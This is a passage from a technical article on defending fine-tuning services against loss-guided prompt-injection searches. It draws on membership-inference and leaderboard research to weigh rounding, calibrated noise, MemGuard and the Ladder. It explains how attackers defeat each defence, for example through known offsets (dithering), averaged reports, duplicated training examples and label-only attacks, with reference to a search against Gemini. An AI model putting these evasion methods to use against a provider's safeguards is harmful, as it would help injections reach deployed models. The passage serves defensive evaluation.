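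The attack on image classifiers used a cruder cut-off, the model's average training loss, which developers often published alongside the model. It needed one query per record and found more than 99% of the members in each of three datasets. Its precision (the share of records called members that were members) was 87.4% on photographs in 100 categories, 69.4% on photographs in 10 categories, and 50.5% on handwritten digits, where it called almost everything a member.

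A fine-tuning service that returns only the average training loss for a batch may hide individual candidates from a prompt search. But if a developer published that average, outsiders could still use it as a cut-off for membership inference.

An even simpler attack ignores the scores and guesses "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack because its accuracy depends only on the gap between the model's accuracy on training records and on new ones:

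attack accuracy = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

If a model correctly labels every training record and 60% of new records, the gap attack is right 70% of the time. Altering the scores can't reduce that figure unless it also changes the predicted labels.

### Rounding, flattening and withholding scores

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) reported the first tests of altered scores. The attacker trains several "shadow models" that imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, they can train a classifier to tell from a model's output probabilities whether a record was in its training data. On a dataset of retail purchases, this attack had a median accuracy of 94% against models built with Google's service and 74% against models built with Amazon's.

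They then tested defences on two models they had trained themselves. One sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles, and the other sorted Texas hospital stays into 100 classes. The table gives the attack's accuracy and the model's accuracy on new records.

| Defence | Attack, purchases | Model, purchases | Attack, hospital | Model, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 66% | 83% | 55% |
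| Only the top three probabilities | 92% | 66% | 83% | 55% |
| Probabilities rounded to three digits | 92% | 66% | 83% | 55% |
| Probabilities rounded to one digit | 89% | 66% | 81% | 55% |
| Flattened probabilities (temperature 20) | 84% | 66% | 76% | 55% |
| Only the label | 66% | 66% | 73% | 55% |
| Moderate regularisation | 77% | 72% | 66% | 56% |
| Strong regularisation | 53% | 63% | 52% | 35% |

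Rounding to three digits had no measurable effect, and rounding to one digit reduced the attack's success by only two or three points. This is probably because an overfitted model's probabilities often differ between members and non-members by much more than 0.1. For example, 0.98 and 0.63 become 1.0 and 0.6, which are still easy to tell apart.

Withholding the probabilities had a much larger effect, but the attack still did better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues explain that when the model makes mistakes, it assigns members and non-members to different wrong classes, which helps the attacker tell them apart.

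Flattening is a weaker defence than this result suggests. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. An attacker who knows that the temperature is 20 can recover the original probabilities by raising each returned probability to the 20th power and rescaling the results to sum to one, unless the service has also rounded them. The fall from 92% to 84% therefore reflects this particular attack more than the information available to an attacker. Similarly, multiplying every fine-tuning loss by the same positive constant would leave the ranking of candidates unchanged.

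Regularisation changes the model instead of editing its scores. The version in the table penalises large weights during training, which discourages the model from memorising individual records. A moderate penalty weakened the attack considerably and also made both models more accurate. A strong penalty made the attack little better than guessing, but cut the hospital model's accuracy from 55% to 35%.

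### Noise designed to mislead the attacker

Rounding takes no account of how an attacker will use the score. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) introduced a two-phase defence of the same name, which adds noise designed to mislead an attacker's classifier.

The defender first trains its own classifier to detect members. For each query, MemGuard then looks for a small change to the model's probabilities that would leave this classifier evenly split between "member" and "non-member". The change must keep the predicted label the same, and the altered numbers must still be valid probabilities. MemGuard applies the change with a probability chosen to keep the average distortion within a set limit. Distortion is the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities, which can't exceed 2.

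The defender doesn't know which classifier the attacker will use, so MemGuard relies on the fact that a small change that fools one classifier often fools others trained for the same task.

If MemGuard made a new random choice each time about whether to apply the change, an attacker could repeat the query, see both versions of the probabilities, and often work out which was true. MemGuard therefore derives the choice from the query, so the same record always gets the same answer. It first rounds the query's values so that tiny changes to a record don't produce a fresh choice. An attacker gains nothing by repeating the query and averaging the answers, although this would help a prompt search that faced fresh noise each time.

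Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on records of places people had visited, the Texas hospital data, and images of tissue. Without the defence, their best attacks were right 81.1%, 74.0% and 63.3% of the time, respectively. MemGuard never changed the predicted labels. An average distortion of about 0.8 on the location data, and about 0.7 on the tissue images, reduced the accuracy of every attack they tried to that of random guessing.

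But their location model classified every training record correctly and only 60.3% of new ones, so the gap attack would have been right about 70% of the time. MemGuard doesn't change the predicted labels, so it can't affect the gap attack. The attacks that used the probabilities did much worse than this one, which ignores them, and that suggests they were weak attacks.

### Attackers who knew about the defence

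Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, retested MemGuard with much simpler attacks. These included the gap attack and one that guessed "member" when the probability of the correct label was above a cut-off set separately for each class. Song and Mittal recommend assuming that attackers know the defence and can apply it to their own shadow models when choosing the cut-offs.

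| Attack | Location data | Hospital data |
|---|---|---|
| Best result with no defence | 81.1% | 79.4% |
| Best result reported by Jia and colleagues against MemGuard | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| Gap attack against MemGuard | 68.7% | 74.2% |
| Probability cut-off against MemGuard | 69.1% | 74.1% |

MemGuard still lowered the best attack's accuracy by 12 points on the location data and 5 on the hospital data, but left it far above guessing. The last two rows are almost identical, so the altered probabilities gave these attackers very little information beyond the labels. MemGuard seems to have protected the scores quite well against a simple cut-off, and most of the remaining leakage came from the labels.

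Song and Mittal explain why the original tests missed this. Four of the six attacks did not account for the defence. The other two allowed for some noise but did not make full use of how MemGuard generated it. One of these two rounded the altered probabilities to one decimal place, which helped little when the changes were large.

Song and Mittal also tested adversarial regularisation, which trains a model to classify records correctly while fooling a membership classifier. Its developers had reported an attack accuracy of 51.6% on the purchase data, but Song and Mittal reached 59.5%. The defence also lowered the model's accuracy from 80.9% to 76.6%. It protected the model no better than stopping training early, which gave about the same model accuracy and a best attack accuracy of 59.2%.

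Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimated a model's hidden confidence score from its labels alone. They made many slightly altered copies of a record and counted how often the model still gave the correct label. Labels for training records tend to stay correct under more alteration, because these records usually lie further from the boundary between classes. The share of copies labelled correctly can therefore be used in place of the confidence score.

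| Attack | Hospital | Purchases | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 73.9% | 67.1% | 72.1% |
| Uses probabilities, no defence | 84.0% | 86.1% | 92.6% |
| Uses probabilities, against MemGuard | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Uses labels of altered copies, with or without MemGuard | 80.3% | 87.4% | 89.2% |

On two datasets, the label-only attack came within four points of the attack that used undefended probabilities, and on the third it did slightly better. It used 10,000 queries per record. On a set of photographs, a related attack needed about 2,500 queries to match the best attack that used probabilities, and cost roughly $0.25 per record.

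These results change how to read the earlier table from Shokri and colleagues. Returning only the label had cut their attack on the purchase data from 92% to 66%, but an attacker who sent many queries could recover most of that loss. Withholding the scores had mainly increased the number of queries an attacker needed. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that limiting queries would help much, because an attacker can open many accounts.

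"Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks" calls defences that hide or alter a model's confidence scores "confidence masking". In its tests, only differentially private training and strong regularisation consistently reduced the leak of membership information, and both lowered accuracy. Models trained with differential privacy matched the accuracy of undefended models only at values of ε above 100, where the formal privacy guarantee is very weak. The loss of accuracy was much smaller when training started from a model already trained on other data and used differential privacy only for the additional training.

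### Language models

Label-only attacks were harder to adapt to language models. A large language model is trained on most of its pre-training text only once or a few times, so it behaves much the same on that text as on new text. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) first tested attacks that alter the start of a text and check how much the model's continuation changes. On Wikipedia text, these attacks had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.51. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

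PETAL estimates the loss from the model's answers. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a text, records the next token it writes, and measures how close that token is in meaning to the real one. The attacker repeats this for every token. A linear formula, fitted on an open model such as GPT-2 XL, converts each similarity into an estimated log probability, and the average gives an estimated loss. This works because similarity and log probability are correlated (0.765 on the Wikipedia text).

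The table compares PETAL with an attack that uses the true loss. The first five rows are for Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and the last two are for models that other developers fine-tuned.

| Text | AUC with the true loss | AUC with PETAL |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Computer code | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 0.66 | 0.58 |
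| Medical conversations, fine-tuned model | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| History texts, fine-tuned model | 0.75 | 0.74 |

PETAL was clearly weaker on the scientific papers. PETAL's developers suspect that GPT-2 XL handles LaTeX code and special characters too poorly to give a good fit. PETAL also did worse than the true loss on some texts when the attacker could tolerate few false alarms. On the mathematics problems, with only 1% of non-members wrongly called members, an attack using the true loss identified 42.7% of members and PETAL 29.2%. PETAL also needs one query per token. With queries for only a quarter of the tokens, its AUC on the Wikipedia text fell from 0.64 to 0.57.

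He and colleagues argue that MemGuard would not stop PETAL, because it preserves the token the model ranks highest. They infer this from how MemGuard works, but it follows directly when the model always outputs its top-ranked token.

The attack that PETAL nearly matched on the fine-tuned models is a simple one that uses the loss directly. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger attack for anyone who can see log probabilities. The attack measures the log probability of a record's desired output, then measures it again with related text placed before the record. The related text helps less if the model was trained on the record, because fine-tuning has already lowered the loss on that record about as far as it will go. On medical conversations, this attack had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.847 and 0.837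 for two earlier attacks. On news summaries, it identified 51.8% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 19.5% for one of the earlier attacks.

Lu and colleagues used different models and data, so their figures can't be compared directly with PETAL's. Still, seeing the probabilities may give an attacker a larger advantage than the PETAL results suggest. Zhu and Yang (2026) report in *Have You Ever Seen Them?* that Lu and colleagues also have a label-only version, which replaces log probabilities with similarity in meaning.

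Zhu and Yang's own attack has a different aim, which is to determine whether a model's training data contained information about a particular person or organisation. They prompt the model with a few known facts, using methods adapted from investigative interviews, and compare its answers for consistency in meaning. Using only the generated text, they reached an AUC of up to 0.97 for people and did less well for organisations. Like the attacks on Gemini 2.5 that reworded injections using only the model's answers, this attack doesn't try to reconstruct a missing score.

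### Where prompt search differs

Rounding did little to stop membership inference, but this is weak evidence that it would fail against a prompt search. The reason is the size of the differences each attacker needs to see. Suppose the losses of members and of non-members are both normally distributed with standard deviation w, and the two averages are g apart. If a service adds noise with scale σ, the best cut-off is right with probability

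Φ(g / (2√(w² + σ²)))

With w = 1 and g = 2, the attack is right 84% of the time without noise and 81% of the time with σ = 0.5. If a prompt search scored each candidate once and the candidates had a spread of 0.1, the same noise would cut the average gain from one step by about 80%. These values are illustrative, but the differences in a real prompt search are probably also much smaller than those in membership inference.

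The attack by Lu and colleagues is more like a prompt search, because it depends on how much a log probability changes between two related queries. Noise or rounding would probably harm it more than an attack that uses a simple cut-off, so it would be a more informative test of altered scores.

On the other hand, an attacker searching for a prompt injection can recover from mistakes more easily than a membership attacker, who usually has no way to check a guess about a record. The prompt attacker can test a candidate on the model and discard a false success before using it. They can also choose their own inputs, so if the differences between candidates are too small to detect through the noise, they can try larger changes to the prompt. A membership attacker has to work with a given record and variations on it.

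This freedom also makes it hard to design an equivalent of MemGuard for fine-tuning loss. MemGuard exploits a weakness in trained classifiers, whose output can change after a small, carefully chosen change to the input. A greedy search doesn't have this weakness, so to do it much damage, the service has to alter the losses enough to make the search choose a candidate substantially worse than the best one. The service would also need to know which of a customer's examples were competing candidates.

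A hidden score may be harder for an attacker to replace in a prompt search than in membership inference. Choquette-Choo and colleagues could estimate confidence from labels because small changes to a record often changed the label. Early in a prompt search, the candidates usually fail in similar ways, and an estimate like PETAL's would probably be too coarse to rank them, since it relies on an approximate relationship between similarity and probability. Hiding the loss could therefore hinder a token-by-token search more than hiding probabilities hindered membership inference, but an attacker could still switch to a method that needs only the answers.

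Despite these differences, a vendor that tested a noised loss only against a search designed for exact losses would repeat the mistakes of the MemGuard tests. The vendor should also test an attack that doesn't use the loss, such as the random-number search on Gemini, which plays the same role as the gap attack. If the search with altered losses does worse than the one with random numbers, it is probably badly adapted, because an attacker can always ignore the losses. If the alteration makes the loss less useful to developers, the vendor should compare it with a simpler defence that inconveniences them about as much, as Song and Mittal did with early stopping.

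The largest difference is in what a vendor can do about the underlying problem. Membership inference exploits traces that individual records leave in a model, and the model often works as well or better without them, so moderate regularisation could weaken the attack and improve the model at the same time. Yeom and colleagues also proved that training with differential privacy limits any membership attacker's advantage to e^ε − 1.

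A prompt search uses the way the model's probabilities change with the prompt, as they must in any useful model, and doesn't depend on memorised records. Limiting each example's influence on the weights would not have stopped the attack on Gemini, which relied on fine-tuning jobs that left the model almost unchanged. The nearest equivalent to fixing the problem at its source is to train the model to ignore injected instructions, as Google did for Gemini 2.5. This can make successful prompts much rarer, but an attacker could still use the loss to see which candidates came closest.

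## Rounding the reported loss

Labunets and colleagues report four losses that show how coarse rounding can be without hiding anything. They gave Gemini the prompt "Repeat this: quick brown fox", with the correct answer and three increasingly garbled versions of it as desired outputs.

| Desired output | Reported loss | Nearest ten | Nearest hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.08243 | 20 | 0 |
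| First word wrong | 41.72246 | 40 | 0 |
| First two words wrong | 57.49492 | 60 | 100 |
| All wrong | 75.69193 | 80 | 100 |

Rounding to the nearest ten keeps all four losses in order, but those losses come from large changes to the desired output. The smallest gap is 15.8, which would make one output about seven million times less probable than the other. The gaps between candidates in a prompt search are probably much smaller.

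### Ties instead of errors

Rounding can make two losses tie, but unlike noise, it can't put them in the wrong order, because the lower loss never rounds to a higher number than the other.

Two losses at least one rounding step (Δ) apart always get different reported values. Losses closer than that get different reported values only when a rounding boundary, the point where the reported value changes, falls between them. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of this is d/Δ for losses d apart. With losses of 2.303 and 2.120 and a step of 1, the chance is about 18%.

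The effect of rounding on a greedy search depends on the size of Δ relative to the spread (s) of the candidates' true losses. The next table uses the same model as before, with 1,000 candidates whose losses are normally distributed. The search picks at random among candidates tied for the lowest reported loss, and the gains are averages over all positions of the rounding boundaries.

| Rounding step | Chance that a boundary separates the candidates | Average gain | Share of the gain without rounding |
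|---|---|---|---|
| s | 100% | 3.02s | 93% |
| 3s | 100% | 2.18s | 67% |
| 10s | 65% | 0.75s | 23% |
| 30s | 22% | 0.25s | 8% |

Rounding with a step equal to the spread is therefore almost useless as a defence. Once the step is wider than the whole range of candidate losses, the average gain for K candidates is

average gain = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)) × s²/Δ

For 1,000 candidates the sum in brackets is about 7.5. Doubling an already wide step halves the average gain.

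A vendor has to know how its service scales the loss before it can use these figures. Suppose the total loss over an output has a spread of s = 0.1 across the candidates. Rounding the total to whole numbers gives Δ = 10s. If the service divides the loss by the number of tokens, the spread for a 20-token output falls to 0.005, and a step of 0.05 has the same effect. The customer chooses the output's length, so one fixed step would not protect every job equally.

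### A step ten times the spread

At Δ = 10s, the result of each search step depends mostly on where the nearest rounding boundary falls. With 10 candidates, all of them tie about 69% of the time. With 1,000, the lowest and highest losses are typically about 6.5s apart, so a boundary separates them about 65% of the time.

When a boundary falls exactly at the mean, half the candidates get the lower value. The attacker can't tell these apart, but picking one at random still gains 0.8s on average, because the lower half of a normal distribution lies that far below the mean on average. When the boundary is two spreads below the mean, only about 23 of the 1,000 candidates get the lower value, and picking one of them at random gains about 2.4s. The attacker gains most when the boundary is about 2.7 spreads below the mean, where the average gain is 2.9s, or 90% of what exact losses would give. So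 if the boundary is in the right place, knowing only which side of it each candidate falls on can be nearly as useful as knowing the exact losses.

But a search won't have a well-placed boundary at every step, because after it crosses one, the next is almost 10s further down. If the candidates have the same average loss as the current prompt and the next boundary is 3s below that average, the chance that at least one of 1,000 candidates crosses it is 74%. The chance falls to 3% at 4s and about 1 in 3,500 at 5s. The search on Gemini kept its current prompt when no candidate scored better, and ran 90 fine-tuning jobs per task, so with these numbers it would probably have stalled. The average gain of 0.75s in the table doesn't reflect this, because it is calculated as if the boundary's position were new at every step.

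The stall depends on the normal distribution, though. A candidate that is better than the rest by a full step always gets a lower reported loss. If a few token changes help far more than most, rounding will hide the ordinary improvements but still reveal the large ones. An attacker could also change several tokens at once. If their effects added up, changing four would double s and turn a step of 10s into one of 5s.

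### Offsets, noise and moving boundaries

If the service always rounds the same loss to the same value, an attacker learns nothing by scoring a candidate again. This is an advantage over adding fresh noise, but it disappears if the loss varies between scorings before the service rounds it.

Take the losses 2.303 and 2.120 again, both of which round to 2. Adding 0.3 to each gives 2.603 and 2.420, which round to 3 and 2, so the first loss must be larger. Averaging over several known offsets also gives an estimate of each loss. With ten offsets from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the rounded values average 2.8 for the first loss and 2.6 for the second. Subtracting the average offset of 0.45 leaves 2.35 and 2.15, each within 0.05 of the true loss, although every reported value was a whole number. Engineers call this dithering and use it to measure signals smaller than an instrument's smallest division.

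Random noise can have the same effect. Suppose the service adds a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 before rounding to a whole number. A loss of 2.303 is then reported as 3 about 30.3% of the time and as 2 otherwise, so its long-run average is exactly 2.303. For any rounding step Δ, one such report has a standard deviation of at most Δ/2. At Δ = 10s, averaging 25 reports would reduce the error to s or less.

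The order therefore matters when a vendor combines rounding and noise. Rounding a noisy loss reveals no more than the noisy loss, but it can reveal more than rounding alone. If the service rounds first and then adds noise, repeated reports average out to the rounded value, which is still the same for the two losses above.

Gemini's service doesn't seem to have added any noise. When Labunets and colleagues resubmitted the same examples, changing only a setting whose value was too small to affect the model, the losses matched to the last reported digit. Before relying on rounding, a vendor should also check whether a customer could add a known offset.

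Fixed boundaries give away less than randomly moved ones, even if the attacker eventually works out where they are. Drawing new boundaries at random for every report would have the same effect as adding noise before rounding, and averaging would recover the exact loss. Candidates could also come out in the wrong order, which fixed boundaries never allow. If the service instead drew new boundaries for each job and used them for every candidate in it, the order would stay correct, but the search would no longer stall. At Δ = 10s, about 65% of jobs with 1,000 candidates would have a boundary that separated some of them.

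### Limited precision on competition leaderboards

Organisers of machine learning competitions tried limiting the precision of reported scores years earlier, for a similar problem. Contestants submit predictions for a test set whose answers are hidden, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Because they can submit repeatedly, some end up tuning their entries to quirks of that test set, which raises their scores without making their models any better at predicting new data.

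Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, mainly limited how often contestants could submit, but it also rounded scores to the nearest 0.00001. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) showed why this rounding had almost no effect. In their attack, a contestant submits many random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. Each guess kept matches slightly more than half of the hidden answers by luck, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

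With 4,000 yes-or-no answers, the scores of random guesses have a standard deviation of about 0.008, nearly 800 times Kaggle's rounding step. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works with a step of 1/√n, where n is the number of test examples. For 4,000 examples, that step is 0.016, about twice the standard deviation of the guesses' scores. A greedy search would also keep most of its gain with a step twice the standard deviation of its candidates' scores.

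### How the Ladder works

Blum and Hardt proposed an algorithm, the Ladder, that reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one. It keeps a record of the best loss reported so far and uses a margin, η:

1. For each new submission, the Ladder computes the loss on the hidden test set.
2. If this loss is below the record by more than η, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, reports it, and makes it the new record.
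3. Otherwise, the Ladder reports the old record again.

Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the record is 0.30. A submission with a loss of 0.295 gets the answer 0.30. One with a loss of 0.284 gets 0.28, which becomes the new record. A later submission with a loss of 0.275 also gets 0.28, because it improves on the record by less than 0.01.

The guarantee concerns leaderboard error, which is the largest gap at any time between the reported record and the true loss of the best submission so far. "True" here means the average loss on new data from the same source. For k submissions and losses between 0 and 1, a suitable margin keeps this error, with high probability, to the order of

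(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The proof works by counting the submissions a contestant could make. Each new record is lower than the last by roughly η or more, so there can be only about 1/η records. Between records, the contestant sees the same number repeated and learns only that no submission has beaten it. The competition therefore has relatively few possible histories, so there are relatively few submissions a contestant could choose in response. With enough test examples, the measured loss is close to the true loss for all these submissions at once.

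The number of submissions has little effect on the Ladder's error bound. With 4,000 test examples, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises the bound by about 13%. Under Kaggle's method, the error that an attacker could cause grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so the same increase makes it about 32 times larger.

Blum and Hardt also designed a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, using a rough significance test on the difference between a new submission and the best earlier one. In a simulation with 4,000 labels, the majority-vote attack produced badly misleading scores under Kaggle's method but only slightly misleading ones under this version. They then reran a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The rankings hardly changed. Sixth and eighth place swapped in the top ten of the final private leaderboard, and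 the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants, but weaker evidence that it is secure, because the competition had little overfitting to begin with.

### Attacks on the Ladder and randomised versions

A greedy search can defeat the Ladder when the test set is small. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, simulated a contestant who builds a prediction formula one variable at a time. In each round the contestant tries adding each remaining variable and keeps the one from the last submission that lowered the best reported error. The data had 120 samples and 1,000 variables, and the researchers had shuffled the outcomes so that no variable could help predict them. After 10 rounds the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, but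 the expected error on new data was close to 1, the error from always guessing the average.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues responded by adding noise. Their version reports an average over several random resamplings of the test results, and fewer resamplings make the report noisier. In their example, 10 resamplings made it hard to find which submission had set the last record, but 100 or more did not. Averaging repeated submissions would undo the noise, so they recommend limiting submissions or rejecting identical ones.

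Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found another weakness, which can be exploited by a method that resembles dithering. The majority-vote attack normally stops getting information from the Ladder because random guesses soon stop beating the record. But a contestant who already knows some of the answers can use them to shift each submission's score by a known amount, so that new submissions keep beating the record and the Ladder keeps reporting scores.

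Hardt's randomised version, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to both sides when it compares a new loss with the record, and to any loss it reports. With n test examples, its leaderboard error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.4), compared with n^(−1/3) for the original. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the errors with a million test examples would be about 0.004 and 0.01. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the majority-vote attack.

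Allouah and Duchi (*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, 2026) tested minimum margins for new records on recent language model benchmarks. On one benchmark, when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, a simulated attacker's final entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 56% of trials. Requiring each record to be better by at least half a percentage point cut this to 8.4%. When the leaderboard also revealed scores on separate tasks, the same margin only reduced the rate from 93.2% to 66.8%. Larger margins helped further but could hide real improvements. Similarly, a vendor that rounded the training loss but reported the exact validation loss would leave a second score for an attacker to use.

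### Why the guarantee does not protect a model

The Ladder protects against a score that looks better than it really is. A contestant who overfits has a low loss on the hidden test set and a much higher one on new data, and the Ladder keeps the reported record close to the true loss. A prompt search has no such gap, because the attacker wants a low loss on exactly the output they submitted, and the service measures that directly. The Ladder's guarantee of an accurate record therefore ensures that the attacker will find out how well the search is going.

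The Ladder also reports each large enough improvement, which is all that a greedy search needs. Suppose a service applied the Ladder to 1,000 candidates in turn, with the current prompt's loss as the starting record. If the search keeps the last candidate that set a record, or the current prompt if none did, its choice is at most 1.5η worse than the best candidate. With the margin η equal to the spread s, the average gain would be at least 1.74s, more than half of what exact losses would give. With no margin and no rounding, the last candidate to set a record is the best one.

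In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. In some runs the agents saw each model's full validation score, and in others they saw only whether it had beaten the best score so far. The agents given only this yes-or-no answer did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks.

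Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were choosing between quite different approaches, whose effects were large enough to detect from coarse feedback. Single-token changes to a prompt may differ much less in their effects. But Bertran and colleagues' rule had no margin, so it would have revealed even a tiny improvement, which would also help a prompt search.

A large margin could still seriously hinder a search. Under plain rounding, a prompt is sometimes just above a boundary, so a small improvement is enough to cross it. The Ladder instead measures from the last record, so the next announcement is always at least half a margin away. With η = 10s, that is at least 5s, and under the normal model a step with 1,000 candidates would almost never produce an announcement. Known offsets could weaken this protection, as they did in Hardt's attack.

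The Ladder would also be difficult to run on a fine-tuning service. In a competition, everyone works on the same test set, so one record makes sense for all of a team's submissions. A developer who starts a fine-tuning job on harder data will have higher losses than before, and a record carried over from the last job would hide all of them. If the record restarted with each job, the service would report the first loss of every job after only rounding it, and an attacker could collect those losses by running many small jobs. Blum and Hardt's simplest design, with one record per team, also assumes that nobody uses several accounts.

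## Adding calibrated noise

A vendor that adds random error to a loss has to decide how much to add. One rule, from differential privacy, is to scale the noise to the effect one record could have on the reported number. For fine-tuning loss, this rule protects very well against one way of collecting scores and very little against another.

### From sensitivity to a noise scale

*Formally Private Definitions, Fundamental Mechanisms, and Algorithms* traces the definition of differential privacy to Dwork, McSherry and colleagues in 2006. At level ε, changing one record can make any result at most e^ε times more likely. Sensitivity is the largest effect that changing one record can have on the released number, which is 1 for a count of people.

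*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows how even a count can reveal private information about one person. An employer that pays for health benefits may see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. If the count rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is pregnant. Adding enough noise to the count to hide a change of 1 would prevent this.

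The Laplace mechanism adds an error z with probability density

(1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b), where b = sensitivity / ε

Suppose ε = 1, and changing one record moves a true count from 12 to 13. Reporting 15 requires an error of 3 in the first case and 2 in the second, and the error of 2 is e times more likely. No report can give a larger ratio, because the two errors never differ by more than the sensitivity. Laplace noise with scale b has a standard deviation of b√2, so a Laplace scale of 10 means a noise scale (σ) of about 14.1.

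The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed errors instead. Extreme errors are rarer, but when one occurs, it can be far more likely under one dataset than the other. Steinke shows that the logarithm of this ratio is itself normally distributed, with mean sensitivity²/(2σ²) and a variance of twice that. It has no upper limit, so the guarantee needs a small allowance for failure, δ:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

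Steinke gives an ε of about 1 and a δ of at most one in a million as typical values.

### Noise on an average loss

Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, since the desired output can be as improbable as you like. Its sensitivity is therefore infinite, and no amount of noise would satisfy the definition. The service first has to clip each loss, which means reporting anything above a limit C as C. Changing one example can then move that example's loss by at most C, and the mean over n examples by at most C/n. Laplace noise of scale

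b = C / (n × ε)

is enough for one such mean. With C = 10 and ε = 1, this gives:

| Examples in the mean | Laplace scale | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

This is close to ideal for a vendor, because a developer who sees the mean loss over 1,000 examples could easily tell 0.13 from 0.20, while an attacker who scores one candidate at a time would see almost nothing but noise. If the attacker compared one report of the 2.303 loss with one of the 2.120 loss, they would pick the better candidate about 50.5% of the time. If a step had 1,000 candidates with a spread of 0.1, choosing the lowest report would lower the loss by about 0.001 on average, compared with 0.32 if the reports were exact.

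Mixing a candidate with unrelated examples doesn't help the attacker. In a batch of four, the difference between two candidates and the noise both shrink to a quarter of their original size.

Clipping alone would also hide some differences. The four losses that Gemini reported for versions of "quick brown fox" were all above 16, so a limit of 10 would have turned them all into 10. If all the candidates at the start of a search are above the limit, the attacker can't tell which is better. But the attacker could choose a shorter desired output with a lower loss. Clipping would also hide the first part of the training curve from a developer whose model starts with a loss above the limit.

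ε is a poor guide to how well the noise stops a search. At ε = 1, the general limit from differential privacy would let an attacker rank two candidates correctly up to 88% of the time, but the actual figure is 50.5% because their losses differ by only 0.18. The C/n formula sizes the noise for the largest possible difference, which is 10 here. The success of a greedy search depends instead on how large the noise is relative to the spread of its candidates' losses. With a spread of 0.1, a Laplace scale of 1 would still remove about 97% of the gain from a step in which the attacker scored 1,000 candidates once each. That scale corresponds to ε = 10, a very weak guarantee that lets one record make a result 22,000 times more likely. A vendor that knew the spread and cared only about prompt search could therefore use much less noise than the formula requires.

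The formula also assumes that changing an example affects only that example's loss. In ordinary training, it also changes the weights, which affect every later loss. A formal guarantee for a whole training curve would therefore also require differentially private training. This matters less for the Gemini attack, which left the model almost unchanged.

### Copies of one example

Differential privacy limits the effect of one changed record. If k records change together, the limit applies k times over, once for each step along a chain of datasets that change one record at a time. The total factor is

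e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

This extension, called group privacy, gives large groups hardly any protection. At ε = 1, it allows a factor of about 22,000 for ten changed records and a factor with more than 400 digits for a thousand.

An attacker writes the whole training file, so they can fill it with copies of one candidate. The mean of 1,000 identical losses is that same loss, and the service would report it with Laplace noise of scale 0.01. Noise small enough to keep a developer's average readable would also leave the candidate's loss readable.

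Scoring 1,000 candidates with 1,000 copies each takes a million examples instead of a thousand, and the attacker needs a separate average for each candidate. But a greedy search can work with fewer copies. With a spread of 0.1, about 141 copies per candidate reduce the noise to the size of the spread, and a search through 1,000 candidates would then keep more than 40% of the gain it would make without noise.

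Averaging copies of an example within one report also reduces noise far more efficiently than averaging repeated reports. The noise on a mean of n copies falls in proportion to n, because the formula treats the copies as n different examples and adds less noise as n grows. The error from averaging n separate single-example reports falls only with √n, so an attacker would need about a million of them to match one report on 1,000 copies.

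A vendor could count identical examples only once, but the attacker could then vary each copy in ways that hardly affect the loss, such as changing the spacing or a word far from the injected instruction. A stricter filter for near-copies would also catch some honest developers' examples, which often share a template. Reporting the mean over a random subset of the file wouldn't help, since every subset of identical examples has the same mean.

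The designers of Diffix, a commercial system that adds noise to the answers a database returns, ran into the same difficulty with groups of people. Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2018), in *Diffix-Birch*, give the example of ten people in a location database who always travel together. Protecting them takes ten times as much noise. On a fine-tuning service, every example in a file might be a copy, so the vendor would have to multiply the noise by n:

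n × C / (n × ε) = C / ε

With the earlier values, the Laplace scale is 10 regardless of the number of examples. A developer's average over 1,000 examples would therefore be as noisy as a single loss. The vendor would have closed the loophole but lost the method's one advantage.

### A secret that is not in the data

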